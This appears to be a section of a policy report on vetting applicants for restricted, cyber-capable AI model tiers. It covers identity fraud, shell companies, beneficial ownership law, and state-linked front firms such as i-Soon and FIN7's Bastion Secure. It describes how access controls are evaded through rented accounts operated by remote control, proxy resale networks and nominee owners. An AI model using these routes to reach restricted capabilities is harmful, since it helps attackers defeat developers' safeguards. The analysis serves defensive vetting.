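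Better face matching could have helped KnowBe4, but it wouldn't have caught Minh Vong, a Maryland man whom a court sentenced to 15 months in December 2025. Vong appeared in person on a video interview with a company's chief executive and held up his own genuine driving licence and US passport. Somebody in China then did the work, which included software for the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong had obtained jobs at 13 companies in this way.

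Other Americans have let workers use their identities. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas in schemes that affected more than 136 US companies. Two defendants had taken drug tests in place of the workers using their identities. This suggests that a repeat selfie, or even an in-person appointment, wouldn't necessarily expose an accomplice willing to turn up.

In February 2026 a US court sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, to five years in prison. He had run a website that sold and rented accounts on freelance work platforms in other people's names, and prosecutors said he had managed as many as 871 identities. Workers could buy or rent an identity instead of stealing one, which makes each new attempt easier.

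### Stolen, rented and resold AI accounts

A similar market exists for access to AI models. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of collecting customers' API keys and using them to sell access to OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic described commercial proxy services, which buy access in bulk and resell it to customers who can't or won't sign up themselves. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid suspicious traffic among ordinary requests.

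These cases mostly concern ordinary accounts. Running 20,000 vetted accounts would be far more expensive, since each would need a real or convincingly faked person and a hardware key. But a buyer who wants help writing exploits may need only one account, and could offer to rent it from its owner by the month.

Both companies forbid sharing access. Individual approval from Anthropic covers only the applicant, and OpenAI bans selling Daybreak access or passing it through to outsiders. A hardware key makes casual sharing awkward because someone renting an account must hold the key or get the owner to log in. It doesn't prevent a laptop farm, where the owner signs in at home and the renter controls the computer remotely. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires API requests to come from internet addresses the customer has registered. This should stop a thief working from an unregistered address,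 but not a renter operating the owner's computer, whose requests would come from a registered one.

Catching a rented account therefore depends more on behaviour than on documents. The developer can look for working hours that don't fit the owner's time zone, signs of remote-control software, or a sudden change in the kind of work. All of these can have innocent explanations, since security researchers travel and routinely use remote machines.

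### If the check never made a mistake

A developer with a perfect identity check would know that a real, named person had opened each account. It could recognise people it had banned and stop one person from applying ten times. NIST allows services to search a new face against those already enrolled for this purpose, provided that no more than one search in 1,000 produces a false match and a human reviews the result before the service refuses anyone. A perfect check would be a serious obstacle for a lone opportunist, but a criminal group or a state could send ten different people to apply.

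The developer still wouldn't know whether the person works in security, has permission to test a particular system or means to misuse the model. It also wouldn't know who will be using the account next week. NIST's guidelines don't cover whether someone is suitable for a service. The two undergraduates in Anthropic's review of misuse could presumably have shown genuine ID.

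## Verifying an organisation: registration, ownership and real business

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their higher tiers for organisations, so they have to check firms as well as people. A thorough business check has six steps.

1. **Legal existence.** The developer looks up the firm in the official company registry, using the legal name, address and registration number that Anthropic asks every organisation to supply. The entry shows that somebody filed the paperwork, and usually when. It doesn't show that the firm has staff or customers. Registration numbers are usually public, so an impostor can also copy a real firm's number onto the form.
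2. **Control of the web domain.** The applicant replies from an email address at the firm's domain or adds a code to the domain's settings. This ties the applicant to the domain, but a domain that resembles a real firm's costs a few dollars. The developer needs to learn the firm's true domain from somebody other than the applicant, such as a trade body.
3. **Authority to act for the firm.** An employee with a company email address can't necessarily make commitments on the company's behalf. Where the registry names the directors, the developer can ask one of them to confirm the application. Anthropic requires an owner or administrator of the firm's Claude account to apply, which proves control of the account but not a position in the company. Firms that want to use Claude for customers must also name a company officer who signs off.
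4. **Beneficial ownership.** The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the firm, whoever is named on its papers. Registries vary widely in whether they record this person and who may look.
5. **Sanctions lists.** The developer compares the firm, its directors and its owners with government lists of people and organisations it may not deal with. A match is a reason to stop, once a reviewer has ruled out a stranger with the same name. A clean result means little for a new firm or one with a hidden owner. US financial sanctions also cover companies that listed people own by half or more, even if the companies themselves aren't listed, so this step depends on knowing the owners.
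6. **Actual work.** Contracts, reports and clients show that the firm does what it describes. They are the hardest items to fake well and the hardest for an honest firm to share.

Anthropic doesn't list ownership or sanctions among the things applicants should prepare, although it may check them without asking. OpenAI asks early in its form whether the applicant is a government body or directly supports one. A team with covert government backing has a strong reason to say no, even though openly backed teams will say yes.

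### What Anthropic asks of a small testing firm

A small testing firm without an accreditation, a CVE credit or similar proof has to meet all four of these conditions to be considered for Red Team Access.

| Anthropic asks for | What an outsider can confirm | What rests on the firm's word |
|---|---|---|
| A business registration at least one year old | The date, in the registry | That the firm did any business in that year |
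| Public information about its testing services | That the information exists | That anybody bought the services |
| At least two testers with offensive security certifications | The certificates, if the issuer has a public directory | That the testers work for the firm |
| A redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months | The job, if the client is named and confirms it | Nearly everything, if the client's name is blacked out |

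The one-year rule delays attackers and should deter opportunists who want access this week. It is less effective against a group that plans ahead or buys an unused company registered years ago. Formation agents sell such companies openly. The rule also excludes a real firm founded six months ago, even if its founders have tested systems for twenty years.

The last condition would be the strongest if Anthropic required a client it could telephone. Because the firm may choose among three items, a dishonest firm can send a redacted report instead, and a language model can write a convincing one in minutes. Firms have good reason to redact these reports, because they list the client's weaknesses and most contracts forbid sharing them. A developer could find the client's telephone number itself and ask only whether and when the firm tested the client's systems, which would keep the weaknesses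 confidential.

Together, the four conditions make it fairly hard for a criminal group to qualify, mainly because they require two certified testers. A testing firm owned by a state agency could meet all four truthfully.

### How owners stay hidden

Some owners put other companies between themselves and the firm. A testing firm's only registered shareholder might be a foreign holding company owned by a company in a third country. A reviewer has to follow the chain from registry to registry and can't trace ownership past the first one that doesn't publish owners.

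Others use a nominee, a person listed as a director or shareholder who follows somebody else's instructions. The agreement between the two is private, so a registry entry can correctly name the legal owner without revealing who is in charge. Nominees are a standard product of company-formation agents, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in *Global Shell Games*. In one of their examples, a plane searched in Bangkok in December 2009 was carrying North Korean arms to Iran. A New Zealand shell company, meaning one with no real business of its own, had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company.

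Most shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding shares in other businesses. Layered ownership therefore justifies asking a firm for a chart that traces every owner up to a living person, but it is a poor reason to refuse the firm outright.

### Disclosure law in the US, the UK and the EU

The United States has largely given up trying to record who owns American companies. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required businesses to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted US companies and US persons. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announces that a final rule in August made the exemption permanent, and that FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. Foreign companies registered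 to do business in the US must still report their foreign owners.

The exemption covers 99.9% of businesses, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026). Oregon leads a lawsuit that 20 states and the District of Columbia filed on 27 October 2026. The states want the court to strike down both rules and stop the deletion, but US companies remain exempt while the case continues, as the law firm Sidley explains in *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

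The federal database was never open to the public, so an AI developer couldn't have searched it. Its loss matters more to police who later investigate a suspicious firm. Losing it also removes a legal penalty that might have discouraged some owners from hiding their ownership.

The UK has moved in the opposite direction, with a public register that names each company's "people with significant control". Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that these include anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions. Four equal shareholders would each hold exactly 25%, so none would exceed the threshold. If one of them secretly directs the others, the register shows it only if somebody declares it.

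For years the register accepted such declarations without proof. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they can register a company, and new controllers within 14 days. Existing directors and controllers had to do so over the following year. By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026). Companies House reports in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) that the process also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Verification should keep fictitious people off the register, but a real person who lends their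 name to a hidden owner can still pass.

A directive adopted in 2015 required EU countries to keep ownership registers, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A later directive opened them to everyone, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that public access violated the right to privacy. Poland kept its register public, while Cyprus limited access to the authorities and to businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, according to Lamb's *What's going on with UBO registers*.

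Newer EU rules, due to take full effect by 10 July 2026, give anyone with a "legitimate interest" access to beneficial ownership registers. *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU*, by the registry-data company Kyckr, finds that 23 of 27 member states have made such access lawful but only 44.4% of registers provide it in practice. According to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, the rules presume a legitimate interest for journalists, civil society groups and academics whose work relates to money laundering. An AI developer would have to show that it has a legitimate interest, and it's unclear whether vetting for a cyber programme would count.

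A reviewer can look up a British applicant's declared controllers for free in a few minutes, but has to rely on what the firm says about itself for most American applicants.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

An international standard requires countries to make sure their authorities can find out who owns a company. In much of the world this depends on formation agents, who are supposed to collect identity documents from their customers. Findley and colleagues tested whether agents actually collected them.

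They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and, in nearly every version, which identity documents the agent would need. The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording and not to the type of agent:

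- In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.
- In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement.
- In the terrorism version, he came from a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia.
- Other versions offered extra money for confidentiality, cited the international rule or mentioned penalties for breaking it.

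A reply met the standard if the agent asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of all the replies, 48% fell short of that standard, and 22% included no request for any identity document. One provider answered the terrorism email by offering to form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

Agents did not reply to 49% of emails in the international sample and 77% in a separate US sample. Most of this silence had nothing to do with risk, rather than being a polite way to refuse a suspicious customer. When the researchers sent the agents who had never replied a harmless message, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers, more than 90% did not answer that either.

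A customer would have to email an average of about 12 agents in the international sample, including those who didn't reply, to get an offer of an untraceable company. The average was about 25 in tax havens and 8 in rich, developed countries. Among US agents who replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

The table shows how agents in the international sample reacted to different customers. The last two columns are shares of replies, calculated from the study's counts.

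| Email | Sent | Got a reply | Agent wanted certified ID | Agent wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| Corruption | 429 | 46% | 33% | 19% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 42% | 37% | 13% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 50% | 32% | 15% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 50% | 28% | 12% |

Signs of risk made agents less likely to answer, but those who answered hardly changed what they asked for. Findley and colleagues report that the corruption profile significantly reduced compliance, but they measure compliance as a share of all emails sent, and most of the fall comes from unanswered emails. International guidelines call for agents to ask riskier customers for more proof, and agents failed to do this whether we count all emails or only those answered.

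Citing the rule made little difference, so ignorance of it probably wasn't the problem. But in the US sample, mentioning the US tax authority cut the share of all emails that produced an offer without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%.

The researchers didn't buy any companies, and some agents might have asked for a passport before taking payment. Agents also earn money from each sale, which gives them a stronger reason to skip identity checks than an AI developer's reviewer has. But a registered company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and an AI developer that accepts a registry entry as proof of who is behind a firm may be relying on an agent who never asked for identification.

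### Whether stricter rules helped

Governments tightened their ownership rules considerably in the following decade. Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. The share that produced an offer without any ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share of agents demanding certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, though outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so the results are weak evidence that practice got worse, but better evidence that it didn't improve much.

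The same paper compares how strict each jurisdiction's written laws were in 2010 with how its agents behaved in the first experiment. Stricter laws went with somewhat better practice, but they account for only about 17% of the variation, so they are a poor guide to how agents behave. The most important outlier was the US, where agents complied far less than the laws would suggest.

Enforcement seems to explain some of the exceptions. Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an untraceable company in the original experiment. Findley, Nielson and Sharman argue that a duty to check customers works when governments license agents, audit them and punish failures.

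A more recent example from outside finance is DNA suppliers, many of which screen customers as well as checking orders for dangerous sequences. Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at MIT tested this screening with orders connected to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them, according to results released in 2024. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt calls obtaining the material "surprisingly easy". The test covered order and customer screening together, so it can't show how often the customer check alone would have failed.

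### Testing the reviewers

The practical way for an AI developer to check how carefully its reviewers apply its written requirements is to send them test applications without warning. The requirements alone don't show this. Anthropic publishes no error rates, and its current backlog of Red Team applications may tempt reviewers to accept a form that merely looks complete.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned something similar for DNA suppliers in 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes orders from customers with different attributes, designed to show how suppliers screen customers and orders and how they follow up. A developer could invent several small testing firms and randomly vary one detail, such as whether a firm has a nominee director or a client who can't be reached. If reviewers approve firms with and without the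 warning sign equally often, they aren't using it. Some test files should copy genuine small firms to measure false rejections.

The developer should own any company it uses for this. Global Shell Games stopped before signing anything, because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime.

Such a test needs more fake applications than most people expect. If reviewers wrongly admit 10% of fake firms, they have about a 4% chance of rejecting 30 in a row, so 30 straight rejections are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 straight rejections. A tier with only a few hundred applicants can't handle that many fakes, so its managers would also have to check a sample of real decisions to see whether the reviewer telephoned the client.

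## Front companies and state contractors

A company registry can show nearly identical entries for three very different businesses:

- a shell company
- a sham security firm, which has a website and perhaps real employees but no honest clients
- a genuine security company that sells ordinary services and also helps a government hack people

Vetters should be able to identify most shell companies by looking for signs of actual work, and most sham companies by phoning a client. A company that does the work it describes passes both checks.

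### FIN7's two fake firms

FIN7 is a criminal group that stole more than 20 million card records from customers of US businesses, mainly restaurants, casinos and hotels. It had more than 70 people organised into business units, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *High-Level Organizer of Notorious Hacking Group Sentenced to Prison*. Some joined through Combi Security, which claimed to test clients' systems from Moscow and Haifa. The 2018 indictment in *United States v. Kolpakov* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington) alleges that FIN7 promised recruits legitimate penetration testing work. Fedir Hladyr, who ran the group's servers, admitted that he soon realised Combi was part of a criminal enterprise. He stayed, and later received a 10-year prison sentence.

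Combi had no legitimate customers, but its website listed companies as clients. Several were US companies that FIN7 had attacked, according to *Three members of notorious FIN7 criminal ring in custody* (2018). A reviewer who called one of them would probably have learned that it had never hired Combi.

After the Justice Department exposed Combi in 2018, FIN7 built a replacement called Bastion Secure. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* draws on a source who went through Bastion's hiring process. The name resembled those of several real companies, so a quick web search returned reassuring results about them. Bastion's website was mostly copied from a real security firm's, and its code still contained that firm's phone number. Bastion listed four office addresses. One had belonged to an unrelated company that had closed, the managers of a Moscow tower said Bastion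 was not a tenant, and Hong Kong's company registry had no entry under the name.

A reviewer who looked up the Hong Kong office would have found within minutes that Bastion was fake. FIN7 meant it to fool job applicants, who rarely search a company registry. A group that wanted a restricted AI model would have good reason to spend a little more and register a company.

The employees are a harder problem. Bastion advertised on ordinary Russian and Ukrainian job sites and offered $800 to $1,200 a month, a plausible starting salary there and far less than an accomplice's share of a ransom. It interviewed the source over Telegram, then asked for a signed contract and a non-disclosure agreement. The practice tasks looked normal. For the first "real" assignment, Bastion provided access to a company's network, but no legal documents, and asked the source to map its file systems and backups. Bastion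 also threatened a heavy fine for installing antivirus software.

A sham firm can employ honest testers with genuine certificates. Anthropic asks small firms for two certified testers, and Bastion could have hired two for under $2,500 a month. A reviewer would learn more by asking one of the testers who authorised their last job and where that permission was written down than by checking certificates.

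### i-Soon, a real company

On 16 February 2024, somebody posted more than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese security company also called Anxun, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, concludes that i-Soon had close ties to the Chinese security services and helped them hack.

In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, alleges that the company worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security. i-Soon allegedly charged them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more for analysing the contents. Officials chose some of the targets, while i-Soon hacked others on its own initiative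 and then looked for a buyer. According to the indictment, it tried and failed to break into more than 100 email accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and it gained access to about 200 at a large American religious organisation.

Inside the company, staff called this work "penetration testing". One product, the Automated Penetration Testing Platform, sent phishing emails and cloned websites to collect passwords. Honest red teams use similar tools with a client's permission, so a product description would have done little to show whether the work was legitimate.

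Before the leak, i-Soon would have looked impressive to a vetting officer. It was founded in 2010 and had roughly 70 employees and three subsidiaries, according to HarfangLab, a French security company. It had over 100 employees at times, according to the indictment. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that i-Soon's website offered fraud prevention, blockchain forensics, security for businesses and training. The company held Chinese certificates for security services and emergency response. BfV found that its college trained more than 3,000 students a year. According to Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024), i-Soon also ran hacking competitions with provincial education ministries and recruited contestants.

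All of this was good evidence of competence. One credential, a secrecy clearance, was a more direct sign of i-Soon's other business. KrebsOnSecurity describes it as the highest clearance open to a company the state doesn't own, and it allowed i-Soon to do classified research related to state security. Defence suppliers in other countries also hold clearances, so this one was a reason to ask about i-Soon's clients and not much more.

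A reviewer who reads Chinese could have spent an afternoon searching further and found better clues than all the certificates provided. i-Soon had been in a lawsuit with Chengdu 404, which is based in the same city and which the US Justice Department links to the espionage group APT41. Cimpanu also notes in *The i-SOON data leak* that the research newsletter Natto Thoughts had described i-Soon as a government contractor in October 2023, four months before the leak.

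Britain did not sanction i-Soon until December 2025, nearly 22 months after the leak, according to Arab News' *Beijing protests 'political' UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025). China called the decision "political manipulation", but the objection is weak because i-Soon's own documents support much of the accusation.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Integrity Technology Group is a Beijing security company listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange, according to Kharon's *Treasury Sanctions Publicly Traded Cyber Firm With Ties to Malicious Chinese Hackers*. The US sanctioned it in January 2025 for supporting Flax Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that attacks critical infrastructure. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group* says that between summer 2022 and autumn 2023 the group used servers and other infrastructure tied to the company.

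A listed company has to publish its accounts and name its large shareholders, so a reviewer would have learned more about Integrity's owners than about those of almost any private applicant. Those disclosures don't show who uses its servers. Chinese officials accused the US and its allies of "jump[ing] to an unwarranted conclusion", according to Reuters' *US issues cybersecurity sanctions against China's Integrity Technology* (2025). Shared infrastructure is weaker public evidence than i-Soon's leaked contracts, though the governments involved may have more evidence that they haven't published.

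The FBI says Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage operation, hit at least 600 companies in 80 countries. In August 2025, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and its allies linked three Chinese companies to it (NSA, 2025). Kharon, which sells data for sanctions checks, notes that their advisory didn't explain how the companies operate, and searched corporate records to find out. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025) sorts the three companies by how much real business they appear to do. The table combines the two accounts.

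| Company | What a reviewer could have seen | What DomainTools thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sichuan Juxinhe | Very little business, but 15 software copyrights | Probably a front for the Ministry of State Security |
| Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong | Founded in 2021; penetration testing, incident response, a research lab, patents | Part front, part working company |
| Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie | Founded in 2018; state recognition as a high-tech firm; a job advert mentioning government and military clients | A genuine contractor |

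Kharon found that the head of Huanyu Tianqiong left in December 2021 and took a 50% stake in Zhixin Ruijie. Over the next three years he appeared as co-inventor on three patents filed by his old company. A reviewer checking either firm alone could easily have missed the link between them.

The US sanctioned Juxinhe on 17 January 2025, according to Willkie's *OFAC sanctions PRC-based actors for compromising networks of government and private entities* (2025). Salt Typhoon had been active since at least 2021, so for about three years a sanctions search would have found nothing on Juxinhe, and for longer it would have found nothing on the other two companies.

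More firms have come to light since. In November 2025 somebody leaked files from KnownSec, another Chinese security company. DomainTools' *The KnownSec Leak* (2026) is based on only 65 documents from an allegedly much larger set. In July 2026 Intrusion Truth, a group of online investigators, named Guangdong Chanming as the apparent developer of RedRelay, a network that almost a dozen Chinese hacking groups used to hide where their attacks came from. Its alleged customers include the Chinese army, according to Cimpanu's *New Chinese cyber contractor identified* (2026). The firm had patents but no obvious public-facing business, according to Cyber Security News' *Researchers Say a 'Ghost' Chinese Company Built the Network Hiding PLA Cyberattacks* (2026). The evidence so far consists of online clues, and no court has tested it.

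Iran has contractors too. According to Breached.company (2026), the EU sanctioned Emennet Pasargad in 2026, a firm it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for breaking into a French subscriber database and advertising the data for sale. A Russian case involves criminals rather than the state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted* describes charges against two St Petersburg hosting companies, Medialand and ML.Cloud. The companies had different owners, so checking who owned one wouldn't necessarily have led to the other.

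### When an honest firm has to share

A firm that applies honestly may still pass on what it finds because the law requires it. The best-known example is a set of Chinese regulations from July 2021. According to BfV, they require companies operating in China to report any vulnerabilities they find to the authorities within 48 hours, and strictly limit disclosure to anyone else. The reports go into databases that the relevant security agencies can search. BfV says the agency responsible for one of these, the China National Vulnerability Database, makes its contents available to offensive hackers.

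An honest Chinese firm that uses a restricted model to find a flaw in a popular firewall has to report the flaw to the government within two days. A state hacking team could then start writing an exploit before the manufacturer has a patch. The firm would not have lied to the AI developer, and its staff might never learn what happened to the report.

The evidence that hackers often use flaws reported under the rule is weaker than the rule's reputation suggests. BfV describes how reported flaws can reach hackers but gives no example of one they went on to use. Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes how Chinese state groups made widespread use of zero-days over the preceding five years. The rule existed for only about the last two of those years, so it can't explain all of that use, and better funding or more skilled teams could have produced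 the same pattern.

The i-Soon files show that some companies supply vulnerabilities voluntarily. i-Soon applied to be a technical supporter of the national database and reached the lowest of three levels, which required it to submit at least five new non-critical vulnerabilities a year. It advertised this status to customers, which suggests that the commercial benefits of helping may matter more than legal compulsion.

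The rule binds all Chinese security firms, so complying with it is not evidence of a firm's intentions or of any wrongdoing. According to BfV, the duty also falls on foreign companies operating in China, so a developer worried about compulsion should ask American applicants whether they have research teams there.

The rule covers vulnerabilities, not AI accounts, so forcing someone to hand over an account would take a different order. Other governments can also issue secret orders. American developers are unlikely to see a US order as the same kind of threat, so their policy on compelled access is partly a choice about which governments they are willing to help.

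### The developers' rules on countries and owners

Anthropic's listed reasons for refusing an organisation access include the legal environment it works in, the risk that somebody diverts the capabilities, and the risk that a government compels access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Any of these reasons can apply to an applicant that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't say how much weight each one carries, so a refused firm may not know whether better evidence would help.

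In 2025 Anthropic also adopted a rule on companies owned from regions where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The rule makes it harder to get round a country restriction by opening a subsidiary abroad. It works only if the developer can find out who owns a company, and the owners of most private American companies are difficult to identify.

OpenAI forbids trusted access customers from helping sanctioned entities or "identified malicious cyber actors". The word "identified" narrows this ban, because the companies above were neither sanctioned nor publicly identified for most of the time they operated. In mid-2026 OpenAI went further and began tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Yubico, which makes the hardware keys, doesn't name the countries or explain what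 makes an entity high-risk.

Both companies also restrict what approved firms can pass on. Anthropic, for example, lets a firm with the extra approval for client work deliver finished results, such as a report of findings, but the firm's clients can't prompt the model or see its raw output. This should stop a contractor from reselling access to the model. It does much less when the client is an intelligence service, for which a finished report on an unpatched flaw would be enough.

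### What a country ban catches, misses and costs

A ban on Chinese applicants would stop every Chinese company in this section from applying under its own name. Its main advantage over sanctions lists is that it needs no investigation and works before anyone has exposed the company. It also addresses the risk that the state will force an honest applicant to cooperate, which evidence of the applicant's honesty cannot rule out.

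Restricting access by country doesn't stop people who avoid applying as themselves. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, used Claude even though they were probably working from Changsha, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A state contractor could also buy a company in a permitted country and put a nominee in charge.

People can also escape bans on named companies by changing jobs. One of the indicted hackers, Liang Guodong, allegedly tried to phish about 63 US government email accounts in May 2018, after leaving i-Soon. Margin Research notes that indictments cause employees to leave contractors, though often for similar firms, and that some hacking groups use the publicity as marketing. A developer should record the people behind a refused application as well as the company's name.

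Excluding a country also harms its honest defenders, who can be hard to separate from attackers. QiAnXin, a large Chinese security company, owns Pangu Team, one of China's best-known groups of offensive researchers. In July 2026 it also published research, useful to defenders everywhere, on a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices. Chinese organisations need protection too. According to Anthropic, the Changsha group looked for ways into foreign governments, but all its hands-on break-ins were at victims in China.

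Firms that are refused access can also turn to downloadable models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, so anyone can download and run it without vetting. A ban therefore denies a firm roughly the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best downloadable one, and that difference changes with every release.

A ban on firms from high-risk countries is easiest to justify for tiers that include exploit development, where a few months' advantage could matter to an intelligence service and state compulsion of firms is a serious worry. It is harder to justify for malware analysis and incident response, which help defenders more than attackers. For those, a developer could review these firms individually and limit the number of users, though it would need reviewers who know the local industry.

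### Warning signs, and how often honest firms show them

Nobody has measured how common these signs are among honest security firms, so the last column is a judgement.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Honest firms that show it |
|---|---|---|
| A named client says it never hired the firm | Combi Security | Almost none, apart from clients who have lost track of a small contract |
| Testers enter a client's network without written permission | Bastion Secure | Very few |
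| A copied website, or offices where the firm has never been | Bastion Secure | Few, although many use website templates and rented addresses |
| Patents or copyrights but hardly any visible business | Sichuan Juxinhe, Guangdong Chanming | Some, especially start-ups and subcontractors |
| People shared with a firm already under suspicion | Huanyu Tianqiong, Zhixin Ruijie | Some, since specialists often move between local firms |
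| Mainly government or military clients | i-Soon, Zhixin Ruijie | Many |
| Tools for phishing or taking over accounts | i-Soon | Most red teams |

The signs that honest firms almost never show come from the criminal sham companies, while state contractors mostly show signs that are common in the industry. For example, big commercial security companies compete for Chinese army contracts. SecurityWeek reports that in 2024 the army suspended one of them, Beijing TopSec, from some services for three years over alleged collusion in bidding.

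Suppose 90% of state hacking contractors have mainly government clients, compared with 30% of honest firms (both figures are invented). If one applicant in 500 is such a contractor, learning that an applicant has mainly government clients raises the probability that it is one from 0.2% to about 0.6%. Refusing all applicants with mainly government clients would turn away roughly 166 honest firms for every contractor stopped. It would be better to ask the firm who receives its findings and check the answer with somebody the firm didn't choose.

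## Spyware vendors, exploit brokers and hack-for-hire firms

A developer that asks firms who receives their findings also has to decide which answers it will accept. Some applicants will say truthfully that they sell hacking tools to the police. Such a firm may be properly registered, hold government contracts and employ excellent staff, so better verification won't settle whether to admit it. That depends on whether the developer is willing to help with the work.

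### How the three trades look on an application

Spyware makers sell software that secretly takes over a phone. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that whoever used Intellexa's Predator against the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis could read his messages and switch on his camera and microphone. Two other well-known makers are NSO Group, which sells Pegasus, and Paragon, which sells Graphite.

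On paper, a company like Paragon looks like a well-funded security business. Its owner, the Florida private equity firm AE Industrial Partners, merged it with REDLattice, a cyber defence company. Smalley (2026) reports in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that the two had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026 and expect to be trading on Nasdaq around the end of the year. REDLattice describes its products as "lawful intercept", the industry's term for surveillance with legal authority. Messieh (2024) describes Intellexa in *Markets matter* as a web of holding companies and vendors. Intellexa would be harder to recognise than Paragon, because an application could come from a member company the reviewer has never heard of.

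Exploit brokers buy vulnerabilities and exploits from researchers and sell them to governments or other clients. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) interviewed people in the trade for *Mythical Beasts* and found that a broker can be a single person with good contacts. Brokers usually sell one component of a hacking tool, sometimes to another broker. Resellers repackage whole products and add training and technical support. For example, the Italian company RCS Lab helped sell Hacking Team's spyware to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan.

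An exploit broker's application could look much like a bug bounty hunter's, since both deal in newly discovered flaws. But a bounty hunter tells the manufacturer, which fixes the flaw, whereas a broker's customer usually wants the manufacturer not to find out.

Hack-for-hire firms break into accounts for paying clients. Reuters reported in 2023 that Appin, an Indian company known for its computer security courses, had stolen secrets from executives, politicians and military officials around the world. Appin's former head denies involvement in hacking for hire. An Indian court ordered Reuters to take the article down and later reversed the order, according to a September 2026 article in Techdirt's *entity list* archive. A reviewer who searched for Appin between the two rulings could have missed the main evidence against it. US lawmakers have asked the Commerce Department to blacklist the company,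 almost three years after Reuters published the article.

BellTroX, a small Delhi company, also presented itself as a security business. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, linked it to phishing attacks on thousands of people on six continents. US prosecutors had charged its director in 2015 over another hack-for-hire scheme, so searching for his name would have been more useful than searching for the company's.

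Hack-for-hire is the easiest of the three trades to judge, because the client has no right to the victim's emails. A developer that identifies such a firm can refuse it access. Governments disagree much more about spyware makers and brokers.

### Vendors that change names, owners and countries

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, maintains a dataset of entities in the spyware market, including vendors, suppliers, investors and individuals. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) accompanied the first edition, which covered 435 entities in 42 countries. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the dataset to 561 entities in 46 countries. Of the 130 additions, 43 were new in 2024, so most of the growth came from finding entities that the first edition had missed.

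Vendors in both editions often changed their names, restructured and moved between jurisdictions. Hacking Team now operates as Memento Labs, and the Israeli spyware maker Candiru is now Saito Tech. Vendors also raise money across borders, and the number of US investors in the dataset rose from 11 to 31 in a year, making the United States the largest source of investors.

A reviewer can follow these changes in the British and Czech registries, which show a company's former names and officers. The registries in Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands provide little or no information. A developer could check an applicant's directors and investors against the dataset, which also tracks people who move between firms.

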